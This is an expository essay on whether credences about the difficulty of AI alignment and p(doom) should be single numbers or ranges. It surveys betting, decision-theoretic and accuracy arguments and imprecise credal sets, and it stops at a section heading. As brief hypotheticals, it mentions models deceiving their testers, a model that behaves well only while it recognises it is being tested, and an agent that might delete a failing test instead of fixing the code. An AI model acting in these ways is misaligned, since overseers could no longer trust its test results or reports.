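# Precise probabilities and deep uncertainty about the difficulty of aligning advanced AI

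## The question: one number, a range or no number

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be. Many state their view as a percentage, while others think a percentage is the wrong kind of answer.

Suppose three people have read the same papers on alignment and seen the same test results. The first concludes that there is a 10% chance that alignment fails. The second thinks the evidence supports a range, say from 2% to 60%, and nothing narrower. The third thinks the evidence doesn't justify 10%, 3%, 40% or any other number, and declines to give one. They could agree about every experiment so far and still disagree about what the evidence justifies believing.

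In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported that he was responding to an employee who had resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific and so lends authority to a claim that no data support. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one, whereas epidemiologists in the COVID debates could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms.

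Real opponents seldom share their evidence as fully as the imagined pair. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that capable AIs with quite different final goals would still seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that more reading might reduce some of the disagreement over AI risk, though not the dispute between the imagined pair, who already share their evidence.

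### The terms

If a programmer asks an AI agent to make a failing software test pass, and the agent repairs the program instead of deleting the test, that is a small case of alignment. Some writers use a stricter definition. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define alignment as the compatibility of an AI's goals with the long-run flourishing of humankind. A system that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned in the ordinary sense but not by their definition.

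Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to align AI systems far more capable than today's with the methods and time available. For example, developers now train models partly on people's ratings of their outputs. If that method stops working once raters can no longer tell good work from bad, alignment is harder than today's results suggest. This difficulty is a fact about the world, even though nobody has measured it. A probability that alignment fails expresses someone's beliefs about that fact and about what developers will do.

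P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, as in "10% that AI causes human extinction by 2100". People differ on which outcomes they count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation, and notes that many experts give no time frame. P(doom) also differs from the probability that alignment fails, because criminals or governments might cause a catastrophe with an AI that does exactly what they ask, and engineers might switch off a misaligned AI before it causes one.

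A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as heads on a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A probability function assigns a credence to every claim under consideration, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the rules it must obey. No claim gets less than 0, a claim that is bound to be true gets 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. So someone with a credence of 0.04 that alignment fails and catastrophe follows, and 0.06 that alignment fails without catastrophe, must have a credence of 0.10 that alignment fails.

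Updating on evidence means changing credences in response to what one learns. On the standard account, the new credence in a claim X after learning E is the old credence in "X and E" divided by the old credence in E. Suppose the speaker who gives alignment failure a 10% chance thinks that the next generation of models has a 0.6 chance of deceiving its testers if alignment is going to fail and a 0.2 chance if it is not. The probability of deception with failure is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the probability of deception without failure is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the total probability of deception is 0.24. If the testers find deception, the speaker's credence in failure rises to 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

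The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A precaution that prevents 100 units of harm if alignment fails, and does nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 10 units for someone whose credence in failure is 0.1.

### How alignment difficulty enters a risk estimate

Estimates of p(doom) are highly sensitive to assumptions about alignment difficulty, as Grey and Segerie point out. A product of three factors shows why. For a catastrophe that comes about through a failure of alignment before some fixed date:

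P(catastrophe) = P(developers build powerful AI) × P(alignment fails, given that they build it) × P(nobody stops the failure, given both)

The numbers in this example are invented. The first factor is fixed at 0.8 and the last at 0.5, and only the middle one varies.

| Alignment fails, given powerful AI | Catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 24% |

The result ranges from under 1% to almost one in four. Because the factors multiply, the highest figure is 30 times the lowest whatever values the other two factors take. The speaker who gives alignment a 10% chance of failing gets a 4% risk of catastrophe, so "10% that alignment fails" and "a p(doom) of 10%" are different claims, though people easily confuse them.

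A probability of doom also depends on what the speaker takes for granted. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom) from the probability of doom given the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. If the chance of its arrival is 0.8, assuming that it arrives raises the 4% only to 5%. For someone who puts that chance at 0.1, the same assumption raises the figure from 0.5% to 5%.

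Holding the last factor fixed is a simplification. If alignment proves hard and the problems show early, small disasters may push governments to act. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from May and June 2026, expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before a catastrophe reached its full scale. Growiec and Prettner argue instead that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, because nobody can correct an AI that has already taken control. On that view, the last factor is close to 1 and the bottom row of the table becomes 48%.

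The imagined pair disagree about the middle factor. Suppose, crudely, that alignment is either easy, with a 2% chance of failure, or hard, with a 60% chance. Anyone who puts the overall chance of failure at 10% must then give "hard" a probability of about 14%, since 0.86 × 2% + 0.14 × 60% is roughly 10%. The person who refuses to give a number can accept both conditional figures and still ask where the 14% came from.

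### Published estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates of "doom" that have no common outcome or date: 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in August 2026, 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", also without giving a date. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put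 existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports figures, now out of date, from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.

Some of this spread comes from the questions. Killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction, and the panel's estimate rises fivefold between slow and rapid progress, a condition that many speakers leave unstated. Differences in wording cannot explain everything, though. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group gave 25% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%, a 250-fold gap on a single question. Moving alignment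 difficulty from 0.02 to 0.6 produces only a 30-fold gap, so either the two groups also differ on other factors or the sceptics think alignment is far easier than 0.02 implies.

Agreement on a figure can also mislead. Kauk asked 241 large language models the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models' training data probably included published expert polls, and Kauk does not treat the answers as independent judgments, so they add very little support to the first speaker's 10%.

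### Risk and uncertainty, randomness and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not know the odds or no definite odds exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a closely related contrast with an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one in three, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two in three.

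Lohn instead distinguishes randomness from ignorance, using the example of a six-sided die. An observer has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Which face lands up is random, but the observer is ignorant of what is on the three hidden faces. The observer knows that at least one of the six faces has a star, might guess from the visible faces that two do, and cannot rule out four.

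Lohn holds that a single probability suits AI risk badly because ignorance dominates there. The premise is easy to accept, given how little anyone has observed of systems far more capable than people. The conclusion needs more argument, since a person can have a credence about a die's hidden faces, such as one in three, as well as about its throws. Lohn's opponent will say that a reasonable guess is still worth having. The two need to settle whether any evidence makes one in three a better answer than one in four.

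### Believing, reporting and deciding

Arguments over p(doom) often fail to separate what to believe, what to report and how to decide. Gold strongly criticizes Hubinger but grants that assigning probabilities to uncertain beliefs can help people compare them and update them as information arrives. Gold objects to publishing the numbers because journalists and the public hear "10%" from a senior researcher and take it for an expert estimate based on data. Someone could accept that objection and still hold a private credence of 0.1.

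Hinton, by contrast, gave a figure in the interview that Scribner quotes, but said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, also calls any guess a wild one, yet says that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. His comparison shows that a person who declines to give a percentage can still have beliefs about what is more and less likely.

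Ranges in public statements are harder to interpret than they look. Hubinger's ">10%" gives a lower bound but no upper bound. Hinton's "10% to 20%" could mean at least three things, and a listener cannot tell which from the wording. Hinton might have a single credence that he stated loosely for a television audience, he might have a single credence that he cannot identify by introspection, or his belief might have no single value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from the ways of eliciting it and from a person's access to it. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the third possibility, an imprecise credence in the strict sense, which philosophers usually model with a set of probability functions.

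Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would prevent 100 units of harm if alignment fails. At a credence of 0.1, its expected benefit is 10 units, so it is worth taking. Someone with a credence of 0.6 would take it too, so the disagreement between these two people doesn't affect what they do. At 0.02, the expected benefit is only 2 units, and the precaution is not worth taking. For someone whose belief spans the whole range from 0.02 to 0.6, the expected benefit lies anywhere between 2 and 60 units, so comparing expected values doesn't settle the decision. That person needs a further decision rule that specifies which options are permissible given the beliefs and the stakes. Someone who refuses to give a number still has to choose, because not taking the precaution is also a choice. A choice also doesn't prove that someone holds a particular belief. An official may adopt 10% as a working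 figure because a cost-benefit form requires a number.

Some defenders of ranges say that imprecision is permissible. On that view both speakers may be rational, because the evidence allows 10% as well as other responses. Others make the stronger claim that imprecision is required when the evidence is thin enough, in which case the first speaker is mistaken even if they never say the 10% aloud. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, takes the stronger view about some cases. He says that a person with a definite probability for every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due". Even Kaplan does not apply this to everything, and a defender of ranges will give one number for a coin of known bias.

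Defenders of precise credences reject both claims. They concede that real people cannot give exact figures for everything they believe, but they attribute this to people's limited computing power and limited insight into their own minds. They think an ideal reasoner with the second speaker's evidence would have a single number.

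## Arguments that rational belief must be a single probability

The case for a single number rests mostly on four arguments from probability and decision theory, which start from betting, preferences, accuracy and statistical procedures. All four support coherence, meaning that a person's credences obey the rules of probability. One such rule is that credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 1, but this doesn't require a person to have a precise credence in either. Each argument therefore needs a further premise to establish precision, and much of the disagreement about whether rational credences can be ranges concerns those premises.

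### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if alignment is hard and another pays $1 if it is not. Someone with credence 0.7 that alignment is hard and 0.5 that it is not regards $0.70 and $0.50 as fair prices, and so pays $1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses $0.20 either way. If the credences were 0.3 and 0.5, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from this person for $0.80 and collect $1.

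Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti arrived at the argument independently in the 1920s and 1930s. In de Finetti's version, as described in Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, a person names a price for each ticket, and an opponent may then make them buy or sell any number of tickets at those prices. The opponent can find a combination that guarantees the person a loss if, and only if, the prices break the rules of probability. Prices of $0.10 and $0.90 are safe, and so are $0.60 and $0.40. The bets are hypothetical, and the sure loss matters mainly as a sign that the person's valuations are inconsistent. The person in the example values the pair of tickets at $1.20, even though holding both is the same as holding a dollar.

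Precision comes from requiring a person to name one price at which they would both buy and sell. The statistician C.A.B. Smith dropped that requirement in 1961, and Peter Walley later developed a general theory with separate buying and selling prices. Someone might buy the ticket on "hard" at any price up to $0.05, sell it at any price from $0.40, and do neither in between. Selling that ticket for $0.40 is equivalent to buying the ticket on "not hard" for $0.60. So this person would pay at most $0.65 for the pair, which always returns $1, and no opponent can use those prices to guarantee them a loss. That would require a buying price higher than the selling price.

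Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, isolates the premise formally. The theorem follows from four conditions on preferences between bets, and Bradley accepts three of them:

- A set of bets that pays at least as much in every case is at least as good.
- Someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- If each bet in one package is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the whole package is at least as good.

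The remaining condition, which Bradley calls Complementarity, requires the person to rank the two sides of every bet at every price. Bradley proves that, without this condition, a person's highest buying prices behave like lower probabilities and their lowest selling prices like upper probabilities. Adding it means the two prices must be equal.

Imposing Complementarity on someone with separate buying and selling prices produces a Dutch book. The person above won't pay $0.06 for the ticket on "hard", so they would have to take the other side and pay $0.94 for "not hard". They also won't pay $0.61 for "not hard", so they would have to pay $0.39 for "hard". In total they would pay $1.33 for two tickets that are certain to return $1 between them. Bradley constructs a similar case with coloured marbles and answers that people decline bets for two reasons. They may have evidence against a claim,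 and then they should be glad to bet on its denial, or they may have very little evidence either way, and then they needn't want either side. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, calls the readiness to take one side of any bet a "very strong assumption" and wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it.

De Finetti read Smith's proposal and was not persuaded. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, recount an example that he published with the statistician Leonard Savage in 1962. A seller offers 100 tickets that each pay €100 if some event happens, at prices of €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another 100 tickets at the same prices that each pay €100 if it does not. A person with credence 0.63 in the event buys the cheapest 63 tickets for it and the cheapest 37 against it. These cost €2,719, so the profit is €3,581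 if the event happens and €981 if it doesn't. Another person has a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73, and buys only the tickets that are acceptable at every probability in that range. This person buys 53 tickets for the event and 27 against it, and makes €3,491 or €891, which is €90 less than the first person makes in either case.

The €90 comes from twenty tickets that the second buyer did not buy, ten for the event at €54 to €63 and ten against it at €28 to €37. Each is a doubtful bet on its own, but together they cost €910 and always pay €1,000. Anyone who looks at the whole offer can see this, whatever their credence in the event. Vicig and Seidenfeld therefore reject the assumption that someone with a range would consider the tickets one at a time. Bradley's conditions also favour buying all twenty, because doing so leaves the buyer better off in every case.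 Wheeler holds that a person with separate prices must avoid sure losses but may pass up a sure gain. If Wheeler is right, people with ranges can miss out on money, though they can avoid this by considering their bets together. That is harder when the bets arrive one after another, as in a later objection by the philosopher Adam Elga.

### Savage's representation theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage started from preferences among actions of any kind, whereas de Finetti had started from prices. Savage defined an action as anything that leads to a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. The two axioms that matter most here are completeness and the sure-thing principle. Completeness requires that for any two actions, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The sure-thing principle requires people to ignore states in which both actions have the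 same outcome. Suppose two safety programmes would have exactly the same results if alignment is easy. A preference between them should then depend only on what they would do if alignment is hard.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the full list of axioms chooses as though they were maximizing expected value, using some scale of value for outcomes and exactly one probability function. A choice between two bets for the same prize shows where the single function comes from. One bet pays if alignment fails, and the other pays if the winning ticket in a fair 1,000-ticket lottery is numbered from 1 to k. When k is 1, someone may prefer the bet on alignment failing, and when k is 999 they will surely prefer the lottery. Completeness requires them to rank the two bets at every k in between, so their preference switches at some point. If it switches at 100, their credence in failure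 is about 0.1. Savage's axioms also require that events can be divided as finely as anyone likes, for example by long runs of coin tosses, and this narrows "about 0.1" to one exact value.

Without completeness, the person may not switch at a single value of k. They might prefer the bet on alignment failing when k is below 20, prefer the lottery when k is above 600, and be undecided in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. Adding a dollar to one bet's prize makes an indifferent person prefer that bet, but may leave an undecided person still undecided.

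Much of the theorem still holds without completeness. An incomplete set of preferences can usually be completed in many ways that satisfy the other axioms, and the theorem yields a probability function for each. Kaplan takes the set of these functions to represent the person's beliefs, and Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce have made similar proposals. In the lottery example, the functions would give alignment failure probabilities from about 0.02 to 0.6. So the other axioms lead to a set of probability functions, and completeness narrows it to one. The sure-thing principle doesn't narrow the set, though it is controversial for other reasons, including the choices many people make about Ellsberg's urn of coloured marbles.

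Savage also limited the theory to small worlds, meaning situations in which a person can work through every relevant possibility in advance. Binmore points out that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside them. The axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. Savage thought consistency was valuable because people can use it to improve their first impressions, and Binmore reconstructs the procedure. The person imagines each body of evidence they might receive, asks what they would then believe, and revises the answers until they no longer conflict. A single prior, the probability function a person has before the evidence comes in, exists only after this process.

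In the earlier example of updating, finding deception should raise a person's credence in alignment failure from 0.1 to 0.25. Suppose that when they imagine reading such a test report, they would put failure at 0.5 instead. They could restore consistency by either raising the prior from 0.1 to 0.25, or keeping the prior and lowering the chance of finding deception if alignment succeeds from 0.2 to about 0.07. Savage's axioms permit both changes and give no reason to prefer one. The person has to decide which of their judgments they trust more, and must then do the same for every other result that might come in.

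Binmore argues that nobody can complete this work in a large world, because some of the evidence will concern possibilities that nobody has thought of. He suggests a way to proceed when such a possibility comes to light. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.9 to "the next model passes its safety tests" and 0.1 to "it fails them". They then learn that a model might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. A model that does this passes the tests, so the probability of this possibility can't exceed 0.9. But the old credences don't require it to be above 0, so its lower probability is 0. In this example, a range replaces a precise prior because the person has learned that their list of possibilities was incomplete.

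Binmore's objection does not refute the theorem, and he considers Bayesian decision theory, the usual name for Savage's approach, at least as good a modelling tool as its rivals. But he denies that it is the only rational way to decide in every situation. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, reached a similar view by a different argument. He treats an expected-value analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. A defender of precise credences can reply that a rough analogy is better than none, and that people can make sensible allowances for surprises without foreseeing everything. This is a fair defence of using a single prior in practice, but it doesn't show that people who decline to adopt one have made a mistake. Savage himself, in a footnote to the 1972 edition that Vicig and Seidenfeld quote,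 called a set of probability functions a "tempting representation of the unsure".

### Accuracy

Some philosophers dislike resting a theory of belief on bets and preferences, since a belief can be poor even if nobody acts on it. The accuracy argument uses only the distance between a person's credences and the truth. The Brier score measures that distance by assigning each claim a value of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, then summing the squared differences between those values and the person's credences, so lower scores are better.

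The person with credence 0.7 that alignment is hard and 0.5 that it is not scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if alignment is hard and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it is not. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if it is hard and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if it is not. The second pair is more accurate whichever claim is true, so the person can know, without any evidence about alignment, that other credences would be closer to the truth.

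Geometry explains why the improvement is 0.02 in both cases. On a graph with the credence in "hard" on one axis and the credence in "not hard" on the other, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends represent the two possible truths. The pair (0.7, 0.5) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that nearest point reduces the squared distance to every point on the line by the same amount, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. De Finetti proved the general result, which Wheeler summarizes, that under squared error, credences obey the rules of probability exactly when no other credences are more accurate whichever possibility is true. In 1998 Joyce extended the argument to a wider family of inaccuracy measures.

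This result depends on how error is measured. If the score adds up the errors without squaring them, both pairs score 0.8 if alignment is hard and 1.2 if it is not, and no other pair beats (0.7, 0.5) in both cases. Defenders of the argument exclude this measure because it rewards exaggeration. On a single claim, someone with credence 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 if they report 0.6, but only 0.4 if they report 1. With squared error, they expect to do best by reporting 0.6. That seems a good reason to prefer squaring, but only for people who already have a precise credence from which to calculate expectations.

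The argument assumes precision from the start by representing each belief state as a single point on the diagram. It then shows that every point off the line is inferior to some point on it. Someone whose credence in "hard" runs from 0.02 to 0.6 corresponds to a stretch of the line, and no point in that stretch is inferior in this way. To show that this person is less accurate than they could be, a critic would need a way to score the whole stretch, and the results on scoring rules for imprecise credences are contested. Joyce himself defends imprecise credences, so he evidently doesn't think his argument excludes them.

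Dominance also gives no reason to prefer one coherent pair of credences over another. Credences of 0.1 that alignment is hard and 0.9 that it is not score 1.62 if it is hard and 0.02 if it is not, while credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72. Which pair is more accurate depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody has measured.

### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald asked which procedures a person could sensibly use to turn data into decisions. Each procedure is a complete policy, adopted before the data arrive, and Wald judged it by its expected loss in each possible state of the world. One procedure dominates another if its expected loss is never higher and is lower in at least one state.

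The earlier precaution, which involves a loss of 5 units to guard against a harm of 100, is a small example. Before deciding whether to take it, the person will see the same test report, which indicates deception with probability 0.6 if alignment will fail and 0.2 if it won't. The person can use one of four simple procedures to decide.

| Procedure | Expected loss if alignment fails | Expected loss if it does not |
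|---|---|---|
| Always take the precaution | 5 | 5 |
| Take it only if testers find deception | 43 | 1 |
| Never take it | 100 | 0 |
| Take it only if testers find no deception | 62 | 4 |

The 43, for example, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100, since the test misses the problem four times in ten. Taking the precaution only after deception dominates the procedure in the bottom row, because it has a lower expected loss in both states. Nobody should therefore use the bottom-row procedure, whatever they believe about alignment. None of the other three procedures dominates another.

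By Wald's theorem, in the simplest case, where there are finitely many states and procedures and one may choose between procedures at random, every undominated procedure has the lowest average expected loss for at least one prior. To prove this for two states, plot each procedure as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in the two states. The undominated procedures lie along the lower-left edge of the region formed by the points and their mixtures. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge so that no part of the region lies below and to the left of the line, and the slope of the line gives the prior. Conversely, a procedure that is best for a prior giving every state some positive probability must be undominated, because any procedure that dominated it would have a lower average expected loss. Problems with infinitely many states need extra conditions, and statisticians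 then have to include procedures that are only limits of those that are best for some prior.

In the example, never taking the precaution is best for anyone whose prior credence in failure is below about 1.7%. Following the test is best from there to about 9.5%, and always taking the precaution is best above that. People with priors of 2%, 10% and 60% can therefore each find an undominated procedure, and the last two will choose the same one. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one of these priors, because it only excludes procedures that are worse than some alternative in at least one state and better in none. The choice among the remaining procedures depends on how much weight each state deserves.

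A defender of precision who appeals to Wald has to move from "this procedure is best for some prior" to "the person who uses it has that prior", which is hard to justify. Someone might always take the precaution because it has the smallest worst-case loss, 5 units as against 43 or 100. They would then be using an undominated procedure without consulting any prior. The calculation also treats the 0.6 and the 0.2 as known. Statisticians can estimate such figures from past cases for a routine medical test, but they would have to guess them for tests of AI systems more capable than any yet built. A person who doubts the prior will probably doubt those figures too.

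### Whether choices reveal credences

Another argument, meant to avoid the disputed premises, starts from the fact that people have to act. A government either requires the precaution or doesn't. If it does, the argument goes, its officials are treating the risk as high enough to justify the cost, so they have a probability, and anyone who declines to give a number is only hiding it.

A single choice only puts a bound on a credence, though. If an official maximizes expected value, paying 5 units to prevent a harm of 100 shows that their credence in failure is at least 0.05, but it could be 0.06 or 0.6. If the same official refuses to pay 15, their credence is at most 0.15, and further choices would narrow the range. These inferences assume that the observer knows what the outcomes are worth to the official. If the official thinks the harm is 50 units, paying 5 shows a credence of at least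 0.1. Extinction makes the problem worse, because a ticket that pays out when everyone is dead is worthless to its buyer, so we can't infer anything about someone's credence from their refusal to buy it.

Suppose someone has to choose at every price, and their choices switch at exactly 0.13. The defender of precision will say that 0.13 is their credence. Bradley parodies this inference by supposing that people had to bet at prices of either 0 or 1. Avoiding a sure loss would then force them to treat every claim as certainly true or certainly false, but nobody would conclude that they are certain about everything. An observer can learn less from people's answers when the available answers are restricted. Kaplan similarly argues that having to name a number doesn't give someone who names 0.8 any reason to think it better than 0.7. Joyce adds that nobody can tell which choices reflect what a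 person really wants without knowing other facts about that person's mind, so behaviour alone can't settle the matter.

The philosopher Jon Williamson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, gives a reason to require a single betting price. He objects that separate buying and selling prices can reveal very little, because a person may refuse everything except extremely favourable odds. A gap between $0.05 and $0.40 might reflect caution about money or distrust of the bookmaker as easily as an imprecise credence. This is a serious problem for measuring imprecise credences with bets. But it shows that bets are a poor way to measure precise credences too, and it leaves open whether the person has a single credence that a better method could find.

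De Finetti and Savage were sure that a person's opinion always has a single exact probability. They compared uncertainty about that probability to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle. If those are 5 and 4, the area could be anything from about 7.8 to 9.2, yet nobody would say that the triangle has an indeterminate area. In their view, a range of probabilities likewise describes what an observer, or the person concerned, has so far found out about an opinion that is itself exact. De Finetti conceded in 1931 that his own moods were vague and that in the theory he replaced them with those of a fictitious agent who had no trouble grading beliefs. He compared this to the way physicists use exact quantities in place of rough readings. The triangle comparison illustrates de Finetti and Savage's view clearly but gives little reason to accept it. Geometry guarantees that a triangle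 has one area, but no comparable theorem guarantees that a person has one credence in the failure of alignment.

### What the four arguments establish together

The four arguments make a strong case that anyone with a single credence in each claim should keep those credences coherent. They also constrain people who prefer ranges. If someone's credence that alignment fails runs from 2% to 60%, their credence that it doesn't fail must run from 40% to 98%, and each probability function in the set must obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives no number at all can still make a dominated choice, such as taking the precaution only when the tests look good.

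These four arguments don't establish that a rational person must have a single probability, and their premises overlap. Naming one price for buying and selling is completeness applied to the two sides of a bet, so anyone who thinks that thin evidence can leave a person without a preference will reject both premises for the same reason. The accuracy argument assumes single probabilities from the start, and Wald's theorem concerns procedures that people can use without believing the matching prior. Defenders of precision can answer that completeness is an ideal of reason, like consistency, and that ordinary people's failure to reach it is no evidence against the ideal. But the Dutch book gives people a reason to want consistency, because without it they lose money for certain. A gap between buying and selling prices carries no such penalty, unless a case like the 200 tickets can be made to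 work against people who consider all their bets together.

Even if every premise were true, these arguments would not determine which probability to choose. Someone who gives alignment a 3%, 10% or 40% chance of failing can pass all four tests. Any reason for choosing one of these numbers over the others has to come from the evidence about alignment.

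## Belief as a range: imprecise credences and the case for them

The four arguments establish no rule against having a credence in alignment failure that ranges from 2% to 60%. This section explains what a person with this credence believes and why someone might prefer it to a single best guess, such as 10%.

### Credal sets

Philosophers represent an imprecise credence with a set of probability functions, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise credence in every claim, and the person definitely holds only the opinions that all the members share. If every member gives alignment failure a probability below 0.7, the person thinks its probability is below 0.7. If some members give it more than 0.5 and others less, there is no fact about whether the person thinks failure is more likely than not. The lower probability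 of a claim is the smallest value any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately by the ordinary rule. Suppose the committee has three members, with credences of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60 in alignment failure. As in the earlier example, all agree that the next generation of models has a 0.6 chance of deceiving its testers if alignment will fail and a 0.2 chance if it won't.

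| Credence in failure before the test | If testers find deception | If they find none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

If the testers find deception, every member becomes more worried and the range moves up, from 0.02–0.60 to 0.06–0.82. The range also gets wider, so evidence doesn't always make an imprecise credence more precise. In some cases, the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Philosophers call this dilation, and critics count it against the whole approach.

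People who hold imprecise credences usually report only the two ends of the range, which leaves out much of what they believe. In the urn of ninety marbles, for example, thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow, so the credence in blue runs from 0 to 2/3, and so does the credence in yellow. Those two intervals alone would allow blue and yellow to each have a probability of 0, or to each have a probability of 1/2. But in every probability function in the set, the two probabilities add up to 2/3, so the credence that the marble drawn will be blue or yellow is exactly 2/3.

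The interval also leaves out how the person would respond to evidence. Someone else's credence in failure might also run from 0.02 to 0.60, but this second person thinks that testers have a 0.2 chance of finding deception whether or not alignment will fail. Finding deception would therefore not change the second person's range. So two people who report the same interval today can report different intervals after reading the same test report.

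### Three urns

The main argument for imprecise credences is that a belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, explains it with three urns before going on to criticize the view it supports. Each urn holds 100 marbles:

- One holds 50 black marbles and 50 white ones.
- Another holds only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio.
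- The last holds marbles of unknown colours.

Someone draws a marble at random from each urn. How confident should an onlooker be that it is black?

The answer is 0.5 for the urn with 50 of each colour, because the onlooker knows the chance. If the ratio is unknown, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, and the onlooker has no information about which values are more likely. James Joyce argues that any precise credence here would amount to acting on evidence the onlooker doesn't have. A credal set ranging from 0 to 1 avoids this, and Joyce would say the same about the urn of unknown colours.

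The case for imprecise credences applies even to people capable of forming precise ones. The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote in 1974 that rational people often ought not to have precise probabilities, even if they have the abilities that Bayesians attribute to them (quoted in Carr 2019, *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*). Peter Walley held that beliefs based on little evidence should be indeterminate to reflect the lack of information. Kaplan's objection is likewise that precision is the wrong ideal when the evidence is thin, not that it is too hard to achieve.

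According to Joyce, the range should include all the probability functions compatible with the evidence, and no others. The philosopher Roger White formulated a strict version of this idea in order to criticize it, on which only known chances justify a precise credence, and otherwise the range must cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. Joyce thinks this version goes too far. Suppose a bag contains coins of unknown bias, but for every coin that favours heads, another favours tails equally strongly. If someone picks a coin at random and tosses it, its chance of landing heads could be anything, but every probability function that respects the symmetry gives heads a probability of 0.5.

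Evidence other than known chances can also rule out a credence. Vallinder has a friend who loves spicy food and has eaten an extremely hot curry with him a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that the friend will have it tonight seems too low and 0.9 seems too high, although nobody has calculated a chance. Alignment is more like this case than like the coins, because nobody knows the chance of failure, but test results and past experience with AI systems may still make some credences unreasonable. Defenders of ranges need to explain how evidence does this, because the strict version would give nearly every claim about alignment a range from 0 to 1.

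### The principle of indifference

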